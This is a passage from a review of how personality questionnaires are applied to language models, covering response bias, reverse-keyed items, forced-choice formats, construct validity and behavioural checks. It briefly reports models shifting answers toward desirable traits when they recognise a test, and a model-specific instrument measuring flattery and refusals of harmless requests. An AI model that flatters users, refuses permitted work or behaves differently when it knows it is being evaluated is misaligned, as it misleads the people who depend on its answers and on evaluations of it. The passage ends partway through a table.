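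Model size made little difference to the bias. Among the 46 open models (1 billion to 70 billion parameters), the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −.14 and −.25, and was not significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok, were less biased. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, and newer ones have come out since Meyer and colleagues tested these in April 2026.

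Meyer and colleagues scored each model twice, once from forward-keyed items alone and once from reverse-keyed items alone, to show that a researcher can manufacture a profile by choosing items. They did this for the five personality domains and nine scales of risk-taking. Every model's two profiles differed more than the average person's, and the gap was wider for risk-taking than for personality. Even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had substantial gaps. A researcher could make a model that tends to agree with items look anxious by picking the forward-keyed neuroticism items, or calm by picking the reverse-keyed ones.

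Response bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly the items correlate, and a shared bias can raise it just as a shared trait does. The models' alphas were between .85 and .96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, which psychologists would usually call good or excellent, but the average correlation between items was close to zero on balanced instruments. A high alpha from a set of models is therefore no evidence of a trait unless the inventory is balanced.

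Meyer and colleagues conclude that the profiles are artifacts of the instrument and not properties of the models. There is good evidence that unbalanced instruments produce such artifacts, but it is harder to establish that the models themselves don't differ, since they may differ in stable ways that these questionnaires miss. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words for qualities such as morality, concreteness and emotional arousal. On average, 16.9% of the variation came from models rating particular words differently, after removing each model's general tendency to rate high or low. A model's unusual ratings on one quality also helped to predict its unusual ratings on others. These differences may be unrelated to the Big Five, but response bias can't explain them.

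### What bias does to the error score

To see how bias changes a trait score, consider what happens when the scorer flips the reverse-keyed answers. The forward-keyed items give trait + bias, and the flipped items give trait − bias. If a share *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the average is

(1 − *p*) × (trait + bias) + *p* × (trait − bias) = trait + bias × (1 − 2*p*)

The whole bias reaches the trait score when an inventory has no reverse-keyed items, and it cancels out when half the items are reverse-keyed. In the IPIP-NEO-120, the share of reverse-keyed items differs between domains, according to the item counts in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025). The last row of the table shows the effect of the 15-point bias from the earlier example.

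| | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-keyed items out of 24 | 12 | 13 | 6 | 17 | 7 |
| 1 − 2*p* | 0 | −0.08 | 0.50 | −0.42 | 0.42 |
| Change in trait score (0–100) | 0 | −1.3 | +7.5 | −6.3 | +6.3 |

A model that would otherwise hit every target exactly would have an RMSE of 5.2 from this bias. For a less accurate model, the bias can make the error larger or smaller. Suppose the target is a brash person, with 50 for openness and conscientiousness, 80 for extraversion, 30 for agreeableness and 70 for neuroticism. Without the bias, the model would score 50, 50, 70, 40 and 60, falling 10 points short on three traits, for an RMSE of 7.7. The bias moves those three scores towards their targets and cuts the RMSE to 2.7. If the target is the opposite person and the model again falls 10 points short on the same three traits, the same bias raises the RMSE from 7.7 to 12.9.

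These gains and losses largely cancel over many evenly spread targets. If the bias is the same for every profile and the other errors average zero, the bias raises the mean squared error by the square of the bias. An RMSE of 20 would become 20.7, and an RMSE of 10 would become 11.3. Bias therefore matters more when testing a single persona, or a group of similar ones, than in a large random test.

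On a balanced inventory such as the BFI-2 or the TIPI, a model that gives the same answer to every item has the same RMSE as the midpoint baseline. The bias estimate helps identify such a model. On a five-point scale, it is +2 if the model always answers 5 and −2 if it always answers 1. It is 0 if the model always answers 3, so checking how much the answers vary between items is also useful.

Balanced keying cancels less of the bias when the target is near an end of the scale. Suppose a model has a trait level of 5 and a bias of +1. The bias can't raise its answers to the forward-keyed items, because the scale stops at 5. But it raises its answers to the reverse-keyed items from 1 to 2, and these flip to 4. The average is 4.5, which converts to a score of 87.5 instead of 100. A strong bias can therefore make extreme personas look more moderate even on the BFI-2.

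### Bias when the model has a persona

Meyer and colleagues tested only default profiles, which they list as a limitation. Their percentages don't apply to assigned profiles, because personas are supposed to differ in traits. If a model accurately followed evenly spread targets and its bias varied between personas with a standard deviation of 10 points, bias would account for only about 11% of the variation, which is within the human range.

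The test also does not detect a bias that is the same for every persona. Adding 15 points to every answer leaves the correlation between the forward and reverse means unchanged but shifts every score on an unbalanced inventory. A test of assigned profiles therefore needs to measure the average bias as well as the correlation.

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave the BFI-2 to three older models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, using 100 personas. They checked whether answers to each trait's forward- and reverse-keyed items moved in opposite directions from one persona to the next. GPT-4 showed this pattern to a limited extent, and the other two did not. However, the personas were everyday self-descriptions, such as "I love to hike", that didn't specify trait levels. The weak pattern could mean that the models had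 a strong bias, or that the personas gave them little reason to vary their traits.

Results with explicit targets are more encouraging. The two test inventories that Cho and colleagues used have equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, so a directional bias alone would put every score near 50. FATE-5's scores followed the targets, with correlations of .97 to .99, which was only possible if the model answered forward- and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions. FATE-5 was trained on questionnaire answers that followed the keying, but the same models also beat the midpoint baseline with only target scores in the prompt, which they could not have done if they had ignored the items.

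So directional bias probably does not dominate when a capable model has a clear persona. A tendency to avoid the ends of the scale may matter more. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared simulated survey respondents with real ones and found that the models chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often on average, and the midpoint 17 points more often. This tendency shows up in the slope and the spread of the scores, but reverse-keyed items don't detect it. If a model answers 4 instead of 5 to the forward-keyed items and 2 instead of 1 to the reverse-keyed ones, its bias estimate stays at 0 while its trait score falls from 100 to 75.

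### Balancing the items and reporting the bias

The easiest remedy is to use an inventory with as many reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed ones. The BFI-2 is balanced even within each facet, which is another reason to prefer it. Reverse-keyed items have a modest drawback in human research, where people sometimes misread them.

A researcher who needs the IPIP-NEO-120 can average the forward-keyed items and the flipped reverse-keyed items separately, then average the two means. This gives the trait estimate from the equations above and removes the bias whatever the share of reverse-keyed items. It also makes the scores for extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism about 10% to 15% noisier, because a few items then carry half the weight.

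This correction doesn't work for nine of the 30 facets, because their items are all keyed in the same direction. All four modesty items are reverse-keyed, for example, and all four anxiety items are forward-keyed, so the whole bias goes into the score. Uneven keying across facets can also distort the bias estimate. Agreeableness gets its forward-keyed items from altruism, sympathy and trust, while most of its reverse-keyed items come from modesty, morality and cooperation. A persona that is kind but boastful will seem to have a positive bias even if it answers every item correctly.

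Researchers can calculate the bias from answers they already have. For each trait, a report should give the average bias across profiles, its standard deviation, and its average size ignoring the sign. The last figure is needed because a bias of +15 on half of the profiles and −15 on the other half averages zero. Readers should also check how a paper defines the bias. Sühr and colleagues report an "agree bias" of 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 without personas, but their measure is twice the one used here, so the equivalent values are about 0.3 and 0.75.

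Reversing the answer scale is also useful because it shows whether a model tends to choose high numbers or tends to agree. If the model tends to choose high numbers, making 1 the strongest agreement turns its bias towards agreement into a bias towards disagreement, and averaging the two versions cancels it. A tendency to agree whatever the numbers is unaffected by the reversal, so only reverse-keyed items help. Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the scale for every item did not solve the problem. They suggest reversing it for half of the items within a questionnaire, but have not tested this.

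### Forced-choice questionnaires

A forced-choice questionnaire has no agreement scale. The model chooses between two or more statements about different traits, or ranks them, by how well they fit. It can't agree with every statement, and if the statements are equally flattering, it can't choose the most flattering one.

Li, Shi and colleagues converted the IPIP-NEO-120 to this format by grouping its 120 statements into 40 blocks of three. The statements in each block came from different domains and were similar in social desirability. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, ranked the statements in each block by how similar they were to the model's nature as an AI. The researchers used all six orders of every block for each of five different groupings. For comparison, the models also rated each statement ten times on a seven-point scale. Each format took 1,200 requests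 per model, not counting retries, although the forced-choice prompts were longer.

The rating scale and the forced-choice format both gave high scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness and low scores for neuroticism. Forced choice separated the traits more clearly, with conscientiousness well above agreeableness in most models and extraversion much lower than on the rating scale. GPT-3.5 stood out from the other models on the rating scale but was more similar to them under forced choice.

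Li, Shi and colleagues also report a consistency index of .78 to .93 for forced choice and .33 to .85 for ratings. The two formats use different formulas, so the higher range does not show that forced choice is more reliable. The rating index is 1 minus the gap between the forward and flipped reverse means, divided by 7. That gap is twice the bias, so the index measures bias, and a model that answered at random would score close to 1. The forced-choice index is the share of presentations in which the model ranked two statements in its more common order. It cannot fall below .5, and random rankings would average about .66.

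The rating results are still useful evidence of bias. GPT-4o's index of .73 implies an average bias of about 0.9 points on the seven-point scale, or 16 points out of 100. Some of this may be reasonable, though, because a model describing its nature as an AI could fairly reject both "Love large parties" and "Avoid crowds", and the formula would count that as a bias towards disagreement.

The main drawback of forced choice is the scoring. In this study, the top statement in a block added a point to its trait's score and the bottom one subtracted a point, with the signs swapped for reverse-keyed statements. If all three statements are forward-keyed, the points add up to zero, so one trait can rise only if another falls. An inventory of only such blocks could never reproduce a target of 80 on all five traits. Even with mixed keying, the totals show which traits are stronger than others but are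 hard to compare with a target on a 0–100 scale.

A statistical model can recover trait levels from the choices. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, assumed that a statement's appeal depends on the respondent's trait, and that the answer depends on the difference in appeal between two statements. They gave nine language models 50 personas with known trait targets and 30 pairs of equally desirable statements. The models marked on a seven-point scale which statement fitted better and by how much. With this format, scores changed much less when the researchers told the personas to make a good impression.

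The forced-choice scores correlated with the targets somewhat less strongly than ratings of the same 60 statements did, although most correlations were still .5 or higher. The forced-choice version collected 30 answers per persona and the rating version 60, which may explain part of the difference. Okada and colleagues report correlations because the statistical model puts the traits on its own standardised scale. Computing an RMSE would require converting that scale to 0–100, and any error in the conversion would add to the trait-score error.

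Evidence is mixed on whether the answer format changes conclusions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews conflicting results and cites a warning that forced choice may replace one response effect with another. For example, a model might prefer whichever statement comes first. Format may matter less when models play assigned characters. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters and picked one of three ways to handle emotions in each of 500 scenarios. When the model rated all three options instead, every significant association with a personality trait kept its direction.

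A balanced rating inventory, with the bias reported beside each score, is a better main test than forced choice for measuring trait-score RMSE. Forced choice is most useful as a second check on whether the personas are ranked in the right order, especially when the context favors socially desirable answers.

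## Checking whether the five human traits exist in language models

A model can pass every check for response bias and still have a meaningless extraversion score. If its answers to the extraversion items are unrelated to one another, the scoring key still produces a number between 0 and 100, but the number doesn't reflect a general tendency. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait it is named after, and researchers have to establish it again for each new kind of respondent.

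### What has to be true of the answers

Questionnaire items have to suit the respondent, and statements about parties are a poor fit for a chatbot. The items also have to group as they do in people. Answers about parties, talkativeness and taking charge should rise and fall together and be only loosely related to answers about tidiness.

Scores should also agree across tests (convergent validity), so a respondent who scores high on extraversion in one questionnaire should score high in another. Extraversion scores should not simply track agreeableness scores (discriminant validity), because two scores that always move together don't distinguish two traits. Finally, a trait should correlate with other measures as it does in people (criterion validity). For example, extraverted people report more positive emotion, and agreeable people report less aggression.

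Comparing models with people also requires measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of a trait tend to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. Suppose the average person answers 3 to "Take charge" and each standard deviation of extraversion adds 0.8. An answer of 3.8 then indicates a person one standard deviation above average. If the average model also answers 3 but each standard deviation adds only 0.4, the same answer indicates a model two standard deviations above average. If the average model answers 3.8, that answer indicates a model with average extraversion.

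Psychologists test for invariance in steps:

- **Configural invariance** means that the same items belong to the same traits in both groups.
- **Metric invariance** means that each item is also linked to its trait equally strongly, which rules out the 0.4 in the example.
- **Scalar invariance** means that the same trait level also produces the same average answer, which rules out the shifted starting point.

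Saying that a model is more extraverted than a typical person requires scalar invariance. Sühr and colleagues point out that the definition of invariance covers only groups that have the trait. Giving a human personality test to a model therefore assumes that the model has a personality in the human sense.

### The case that the traits carry over

The strongest evidence in favour comes from Serapio-García and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, December 2025). They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. The newest was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the results don't cover more recent models. Each model answered the IPIP-NEO-300, the 44-item BFI and 11 questionnaires on related subjects such as mood, aggression and creativity.

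To create variation, the researchers made 1,250 simulated respondents per model by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale. The biographies mention food, family and hobbies but don't specify traits. The table shows how the scores from the two Big Five questionnaires correlated for some of the models.

| Model | Same trait, two questionnaires | Gap between same-trait and different-trait correlations | Different traits (implied) |
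|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 | .39 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 | .42 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .82 | .39 | .43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .28 | .56 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .09 | .19 |
| PaLM 62B, no instruction tuning | .05 | −.24 | .29 |

Serapio-García and colleagues required a gap of at least .40, which the top two models in the table met. Models without instruction tuning failed, and among tuned models the results improved with size. Trait scores also correlated with the other questionnaires in ways similar to those seen in people. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated .74 with valuing achievement and .73 with valuing conformity.

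The last column, calculated by subtracting the gap from the same-trait correlation, shows that different traits correlated at about .4 on average (ignoring the sign) even in the best models, whereas the paper describes the human traits as only weakly correlated. Both questionnaires also used the same prompt wordings. A wording that pushes answers up could raise a trait's score on both, so some of the .90 correlation may come from the prompts. The paper reports only an exploratory analysis of whether the items group as they do in people.

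The tests of assigned profiles are more convincing. Serapio-García and colleagues set one trait at a time to each of nine levels, and for 11 of 12 models the rank correlation between intended level and score averaged .80 or more. Between the lowest and highest levels, Flan-PaLM 540B's median score changed by 3.67 points out of a possible 4, while Mistral 7B Instruct's changed by only 0.78.

Setting all five traits at once was harder. When every trait was set to extremely high or extremely low, the scores of Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o moved by at least 2.5 points on average. On a scale where "extremely low" should score 0 and "extremely high" 100, a movement of 2.5 means that the median scores missed their targets by about 19 points, compared with 50 points for always answering 50.

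Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) calls the framework by Serapio-García and colleagues the first scientifically validated personality test for chatbots. That is a fair description of the procedure, but too strong as a claim that the traits exist in models generally. Serapio-García and colleagues themselves suspect that the good results come from the abilities behind instruction-following and language understanding. A model with good language understanding will associate both "Am the life of the party" and "Is talkative" with an outgoing character, and that alone would make its scores on two questionnaires agree.

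Other studies also suggest that models can reproduce relationships between human traits. *From Five Dimensions to Many* gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and asked the models to fill in nine other psychological scales as those people. The correlations between scales closely matched the human ones (R² above .89), much more closely than predictions based on the similarity of the wording did. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that, when models were given personas, the average internal consistency of the BFI's five scales was .79 to .86, compared with .79 to .88 in people.

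### The case that they do not

Results for untouched models are very different. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, assessed whether the items of five Big Five inventories made sense for language models. The original items did not meet a sufficient standard, but items adapted for models could meet it. They then gave the best-performing inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits correlated with one another at .92 or more, so they were close to a single trait.

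By a rough calculation, whatever distinguishes one of the merged traits from another accounts for about 0.2% of the total variance. If two scores depend equally on one common source, their correlation equals the share of variance they have in common. A correlation of .92 therefore leaves 8% for what distinguishes the traits, and 8% of 3% is about 0.2%. On this evidence, if one model scores as more agreeable than conscientious, relative to other models, the difference is mostly noise.

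Training may be the common source. Zierahn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on socially desirable traits than their base versions did. If models differ mainly in how far training has moved them in that direction, the desirable traits will rise together across models, even though they are separate in people.

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared 365 people with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4. The runs used different temperature settings but no personas. The questionnaires were a 60-item test of the six HEXACO traits and a 42-item test of dark traits such as sadism.

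The human answers grouped roughly as expected. The models' answers to the HEXACO items formed mostly arbitrary groups, and in both models that could be analysed, the largest group consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. In people, higher honesty-humility scores went with lower scores on all four dark traits, with correlations of −.33 to −.57. For GPT-3.5, the correlations were about +.4. Judged only by its average scores, GPT-3.5 would have appeared strongly sadistic.

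This is good evidence against treating repeated runs of a default model as a population, but weaker evidence that models lack traits. If one person took a questionnaire 400 times, the small changes in their answers would not have to follow the same patterns as the differences between people. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that the correlations with dark traits should still have been in the expected direction. That doesn't follow, because two traits can be related across people without fluctuating together in one person.

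Sühr and colleagues also checked whether the BFI-2 items grouped by trait in their experiment with 100 everyday personas. In people, the items for each trait group together clearly. None of the three models showed this pattern, whether the items came in separate conversations or in one. They also fitted a five-factor model to the answers and calculated the comparative fit index, for which 1 is a perfect fit and .95 is the conventional minimum. The highest values were .58 for GPT-4, .36 for GPT-3.5 and .32 for Llama 2.

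The fit index is weaker evidence against the five-trait structure than it looks, because people reached only .71, though on a different Big Five questionnaire. The missing blocks are stronger evidence. GPT-4's internal consistency still averaged about .9, slightly higher than the human figure. High internal consistency is therefore not enough to show that the five traits are present, which also limits the evidence from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*.

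Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, used the lexical method that produced the Big Five. They had GPT-4 write biographies for 310 characters and rate each character on 1,710 adjectives. Five factors did not describe the ratings well. Only two of them were coherent, and Mercer and colleagues named these introversion and dishonesty. With seven factors, counterparts of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotionality appeared, along with a bold-versus-leisurely factor that had no counterpart in the human study.

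*Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) had already found a similar partial match in 18 early language models. The models' associations between trait words mostly pointed in the same directions as human ratings but were much stronger, and no model had a separate component for neuroticism or intellect.

The most informative study of newer models, *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), gave models varying amounts of information about real people and had the models answer Big Five items as those people. The items grouped into the five expected traits in every information condition for Gemma-4-31B, in four for GPT-OSS-120B, in three for DeepSeek V4-Flash and in one for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

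Metric invariance failed in every comparison with people. More than half of the items differed significantly in how strongly they were linked to their trait, and the link was often stronger in the models. This made the simulated people too consistent. The simulation probably produced too few people who, for example, like parties but hate speaking up, a common combination in real life.

Zhang and Ma also tried to correct the simulated answers using data from some of the real people. Adjusting each item's average largely removed the differences in mean trait scores, but it barely changed how well the answers tracked differences between people on each item.

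### Why the results differ

Factor structure belongs to a set of respondents and not to a single respondent, and the studies used different sets.

| Study | Respondents | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zierahn and colleagues | 244 models | The model | Four traits merged |
| Peereboom and colleagues | About 400 runs of each model | Temperature and chance | Mostly arbitrary groups |
| Sühr and colleagues | 100 personas per model | Everyday biographies | No clear blocks |
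| Mercer and colleagues | 310 characters | Jobs, interests and personality facts | Partial match |
| Serapio-García and colleagues | 1,250 prompts per model | Everyday biographies and prompt wording | Two questionnaires agreed in larger tuned models |
| Zhang and Ma | Imitations of real people | Information about each person | Five groups, wholly or partly, but wrong link strengths |

The five-factor structure tends to become clearer as prompts contain more information about personality. We would expect this if the model supplies knowledge of how traits go together and the personas supply the differences in scores. Without assigned personas, scores differ mainly because of training, wording and chance.

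This explanation is incomplete, because Sühr and colleagues took their personas from an earlier version of the paper by Serapio-García and colleagues, yet the two groups reached opposite conclusions. They used different models and questionnaires. They also differed in what they tested, with Serapio-García and colleagues mainly checking whether total scores agreed across questionnaires, and Sühr and colleagues checking whether individual items grouped correctly. Total scores can agree even when the items don't group correctly, because averaging dozens of answers hides much of the inconsistency among them.

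Results from prompts that set explicit trait targets need a different caution. Suppose a researcher draws five independent target scores for each persona and the model follows them perfectly. A factor analysis of the answers will find five clean factors because the researcher put five independent sources of variation into the prompts. This would show that the model can match items to targets, but not that it had five traits before the prompt.

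Capable models can usually express something like the five traits when a prompt calls for them, even though models without such a prompt do not differ from one another along those five dimensions. There is therefore little support for ranking chatbots by their default extraversion, but much more for testing whether a prompt changes a model's extraversion score.

### Answers that lean towards the desirable

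People taking personality tests often present themselves as nicer and calmer than they are. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, 2024) reports the same tendency in a wide range of models on a 100-item Big Five questionnaire. Answers shifted towards desirable traits once a model could infer that it was taking a test. Those models are now old, so the measured size of the effect is out of date, but related evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. Zierahn and colleagues found a shift in the same direction after instruction tuning. Okada and colleagues found that telling personas to make a good impression changed their ratings, although this tests how models respond to an instruction, not whether they recognise a test without being told.

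Balanced keying does not remove the bias toward desirable answers. The desirable response is to agree with "Is helpful" and disagree with "Starts quarrels", and both responses raise the agreeableness score. The bias typically makes agreeableness and conscientiousness scores too high and neuroticism scores too low.

Personas do not always overcome a model's bias towards socially desirable answers. All 310 characters that Mercer and colleagues created gave the same answer for seven adjectives, including "homicidal", "lewd" and "sadistic". These are extreme words, but a model that won't describe any character as cruel may also have trouble reaching a target as low as 5 for agreeableness. A researcher can check for this by comparing the error for low and high targets on each trait. Researchers can also test whether recognising a questionnaire affects the scores, by comparing single-item conversations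 with the whole questionnaire in one conversation. If agreeableness is higher and neuroticism lower in the second version, recognition is a likely cause, though earlier answers could also have influenced later ones.

### Questionnaires in the training data

Models may have learned the scoring keys as well as the items during training, since both are easy to find online. To test this, Han and colleagues gave each model an item, its trait and its answer options, and asked for the score of each option. On the 44-item BFI, 11 of the 21 models made no errors, but Llama-3.1-405B was off by an average of 1.3 points per option, even though it could almost always name the trait an item measured.

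A perfect result on this test is weak evidence of memorisation, because the prompt named the trait and mentioned reverse-scoring, so a model could succeed by understanding the words. The test of exact recall can underestimate memorisation, because a model may refuse to reproduce text it remembers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to remember the items worst of all, with output that differed from the real text by more than eight times the real text's length, but Han and colleagues attribute such results largely to refusals.

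GPT-5's success at filling in missing keywords is better evidence of memory, because several words would usually fit. On the BFI, it supplied the right word for 82% of items, compared with 18% for GPT-4o-mini. The best way to separate memory from understanding would be to write new items to the same pattern, keep them unpublished, and test the model on both the new and published items. If the error is much lower on the published items, the model is drawing on memory.

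Peereboom and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between a newer questionnaire and an older one. The test of dark traits they used was published in December 2021, after the training data of GPT-3.5 and one version of GPT-4 ended. Neither model's answers to it had enough shared variation for a factor analysis, whereas their answers to the older HEXACO items did. Familiarity with the HEXACO items could explain the difference, but so could the content of the dark-traits test, since models can be expected to reject nearly every statement about enjoying cruelty.

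Training data can also affect a default profile in another way, because a model may repeat what papers and websites say about chatbots' personalities.

### Tests made for models

Human tests are meant to tell people apart. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop giving these tests to AI systems and develop tests specifically for AI. Researchers can do this in several ways, which change different parts of the test.

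The smallest change is to reword the items. Zierahn and colleagues showed that this can make them suitable, but the reworded items still did not distinguish the traits from one another.

TRAIT, a scenario test that Seungbeen Lee and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps human trait definitions but asks about behaviour in described situations. Instead of rating "Is helpful and unselfish with others", a model might read about a colleague who has fallen behind and choose among several responses. This is closer to what a chatbot does, and it makes a memorised questionnaire less useful. But it is a different measurement, so a scenario score should not replace a BFI-2 score in a table as though they were interchangeable. When *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compared rating items with scenario items on the same subjects, the two rankings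 of the models were unrelated (the average correlation was −.07).

That study also made the largest change, which was to drop the human traits. Its author, Juan Manuel Contreras, wrote 300 items about things that chatbots are known to do differently, such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis of the 240 rating items left 100 items on five dimensions:

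| Dimension | What a high score describes |
|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, structures answers, engages |
| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds judgement |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated |
| Verbosity | Adds preambles, disclaimers and offers of more help |

The dimensions were almost identical in two halves of the data, and none correlated reliably with a Big Five trait. Models therefore differ from one another in stable ways when the questions concern things they do. But 25 respondents are very few for 240 items, and a strict test of the five-factor structure gave a fit index of only .53, no better than GPT-4's result on the BFI-2. Most of the dimensions also failed to predict how people rated the models' behaviour, so even a test made for models that produces consistent dimensions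 can lack validity.

The remaining option is to start with behaviour. Researchers would collect many replies, have people rate them on many qualities, and see which ratings vary together across models or personas. This avoids relying on models' self-reports, but it is expensive, and the dimensions would depend on which situations the researchers chose, just as the early trait factors depended on which adjectives Cattell kept.

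### What the error means if the structure fails

Trait-score RMSE is calculated from the answers and a scoring key, so it can describe those answers correctly whether or not they have a factor structure. An error of 9 means that the answers, scored by the published key, came within about 9 points of the target. This is useful to someone who needs simulated BFI-2 scores, or to a developer checking whether a change to a prompt moved the scores.

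If the five human traits don't hold in a language model, trait-score error no longer supports statements about those traits. Without scalar invariance, a developer cannot convert a score of 75 into "more extraverted than 87% of people". If the items don't group properly, the developer also cannot assume that a model with the right score will score correctly on new items about the same trait.

For assigned profiles, the size of the error gives some evidence of whether the traits are separate. Suppose a model can set one trait perfectly but can only move the other four together, as the 244 untouched models seem to, once any trait that runs in the opposite direction is reversed. If the targets are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 100, the model's best choice for the four is the average of their targets. The mean squared error on those traits is then 625, three-quarters of the target variance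 of 833. Averaged over all five traits, it is 500, so the lowest possible RMSE is 22.4.

In Cho and colleagues' experiments, FATE-5's errors of 8.9 to 12.4 are far below that limit. Gemma's error of 18.0 with target scores in the prompt is also clearly below it, so both sets of personas must have varied along more than two dimensions. OLMo's error of 25.4 with the same kind of prompt is compatible with merged traits. The limit is lower when the targets are correlated, as real people's scores are, so this check works best with independent random targets.

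A more direct check on the same data is to regress each measured trait on all five target scores. The coefficient for the trait's own target should be close to 1 and the other four close to 0. If a model's agreeableness score rises whenever its extraversion target does, this regression will show it, even if the overall error is fairly low. Forty profiles are too few for a factor analysis of 60 items but enough for this regression. Giving the same personas a second inventory then shows whether the scores agree across tests. With the IPIP-NEO-120, this takes 19,200 requests if each of the 40 profiles gets four runs.

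## Checking whether the measured profile shows in behaviour

Giving the same personas a second inventory shows whether two questionnaires agree, but the model rates itself in both. Most people who assign a model a personality want to change how it behaves. A developer may want a chatbot that takes the initiative in conversation, and a researcher simulating a market wants agents that differ in the risks they take. A questionnaire score is useful to them only if it predicts what the model does outside the questionnaire.

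### How to set up the test

The researcher should write down the prediction before the run, because almost any result can look consistent with a trait afterwards. If an extraverted persona gives less truthful answers, the researcher can say that extraverts try to impress people, or if the answers are more truthful, that extraverts speak their minds. The prediction should include the trait, the behaviour, and the direction and size of the change. For example, the researcher might predict that raising the extraversion target from 20 to 80 will raise the share of personas that speak first in a group chat by at least 20 percentage points.

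The task should not name the trait or resemble a questionnaire item. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that the wording of standard items lets a model recognise the trait being measured. When they rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious, the models' answers to items about the same trait became less consistent. The persona prompt should also not specify the behaviour being tested. If it tells the model to speak first, for example, the test only shows that the model can follow an instruction.

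Traits predict people's behaviour only moderately. Even acquaintances' overall impressions correlated just .39 with questionnaire scores in Johnson's sample. A simulated population in which a trait score correlates .9 with a single behaviour is therefore unrealistic, although a developer who wants an obvious personality might welcome a correlation that strong.

### Accurate questionnaires and uniform decisions

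Weatherhead and colleagues ran the most informative test of this kind on recent models. They gave 473 adults a set of questionnaires, puzzles and written decisions, then gave the same set to simulated personas. They did seven runs of 471 personas each, four with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one each with Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each prompt gave the persona's Big Five traits, demographics, need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) and level of cognitive reflection from 0 to 4 (the tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it).

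Across the seven runs, the assigned scores explained 79% to 96% of the variance in the Big Five scores measured by questionnaire.

The paper's headline RMSE, which runs from 0.445 to 0.690, averages the errors on the five traits, need for cognition and reflection, so it doesn't measure trait error alone. An appendix chart shows the error for each trait separately, and those are the figures to compare with other studies. The reflection test probably inflates the average a good deal. Every Claude Sonnet 4.6 persona scored 4 out of 4 on it, about 1.5 points above the human average, so the error on that test was at least that large. If the paper averaged the errors in raw scale points, the other six constructs had an average error of at most 0.37 to 0.48 in the four Sonnet runs. On a five-point scale, that is about 9 to 12 points out of 100.

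**Reflection puzzles.** Each puzzle invites a particular wrong answer. For example, people asked how much dirt is in a hole that measures 3 feet in every direction may be tempted to say 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. A persona with low reflection should often make such errors. Weatherhead and colleagues used four published puzzles and four newly assembled ones. In the Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs, every persona solved all eight, whatever its assigned level of reflection. The model could make the errors when the prompt encouraged them. When an extra line said that plausible wrong answers were correct role performance, 10.2% of its answers were the intuitive errors.

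The other three models did make intuitive errors, but in a different pattern from people. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the human error rate of 33.3% on the published puzzles, but half of its personas got full marks and most of the rest scored 0 or 1. Only 20% scored 2 or 3 out of 4, compared with 73% of people. Scores on the two sets of puzzles correlated .36 in people and .88 to .97 in these three runs. The models seem to have applied the assigned level as a general rule for answering puzzles, whereas a person may get one puzzle wrong and the next one right.

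Results also depended heavily on the model and its settings. In a smaller test with 150 personas, turning off extended thinking cut Claude Sonnet 5's rate of intuitive errors from 17.3% to 2.3%. Claude Fable 5 came closest to people, with rates of 32.0% and 40.3% on the two sets, compared with 33.3% and 41.1% for people. GPT-5.6 Sol made one such error in 2,400 answers. A behavioural check on one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both return the assigned questionnaire scores.

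**Written decisions.** The personas also wrote what they would do in two situations. One involved a restaurant booking for a friend's birthday and conflicting reviews, and the other a social-media video that contradicted medical advice about a medication. Three language models coded each response for 15 behaviours, using the same rubric for people and personas. These are six of them:

| Behaviour | People | Range across the seven runs |
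|---|---|---|
| Consults a qualified professional | 69% | 99–100% |
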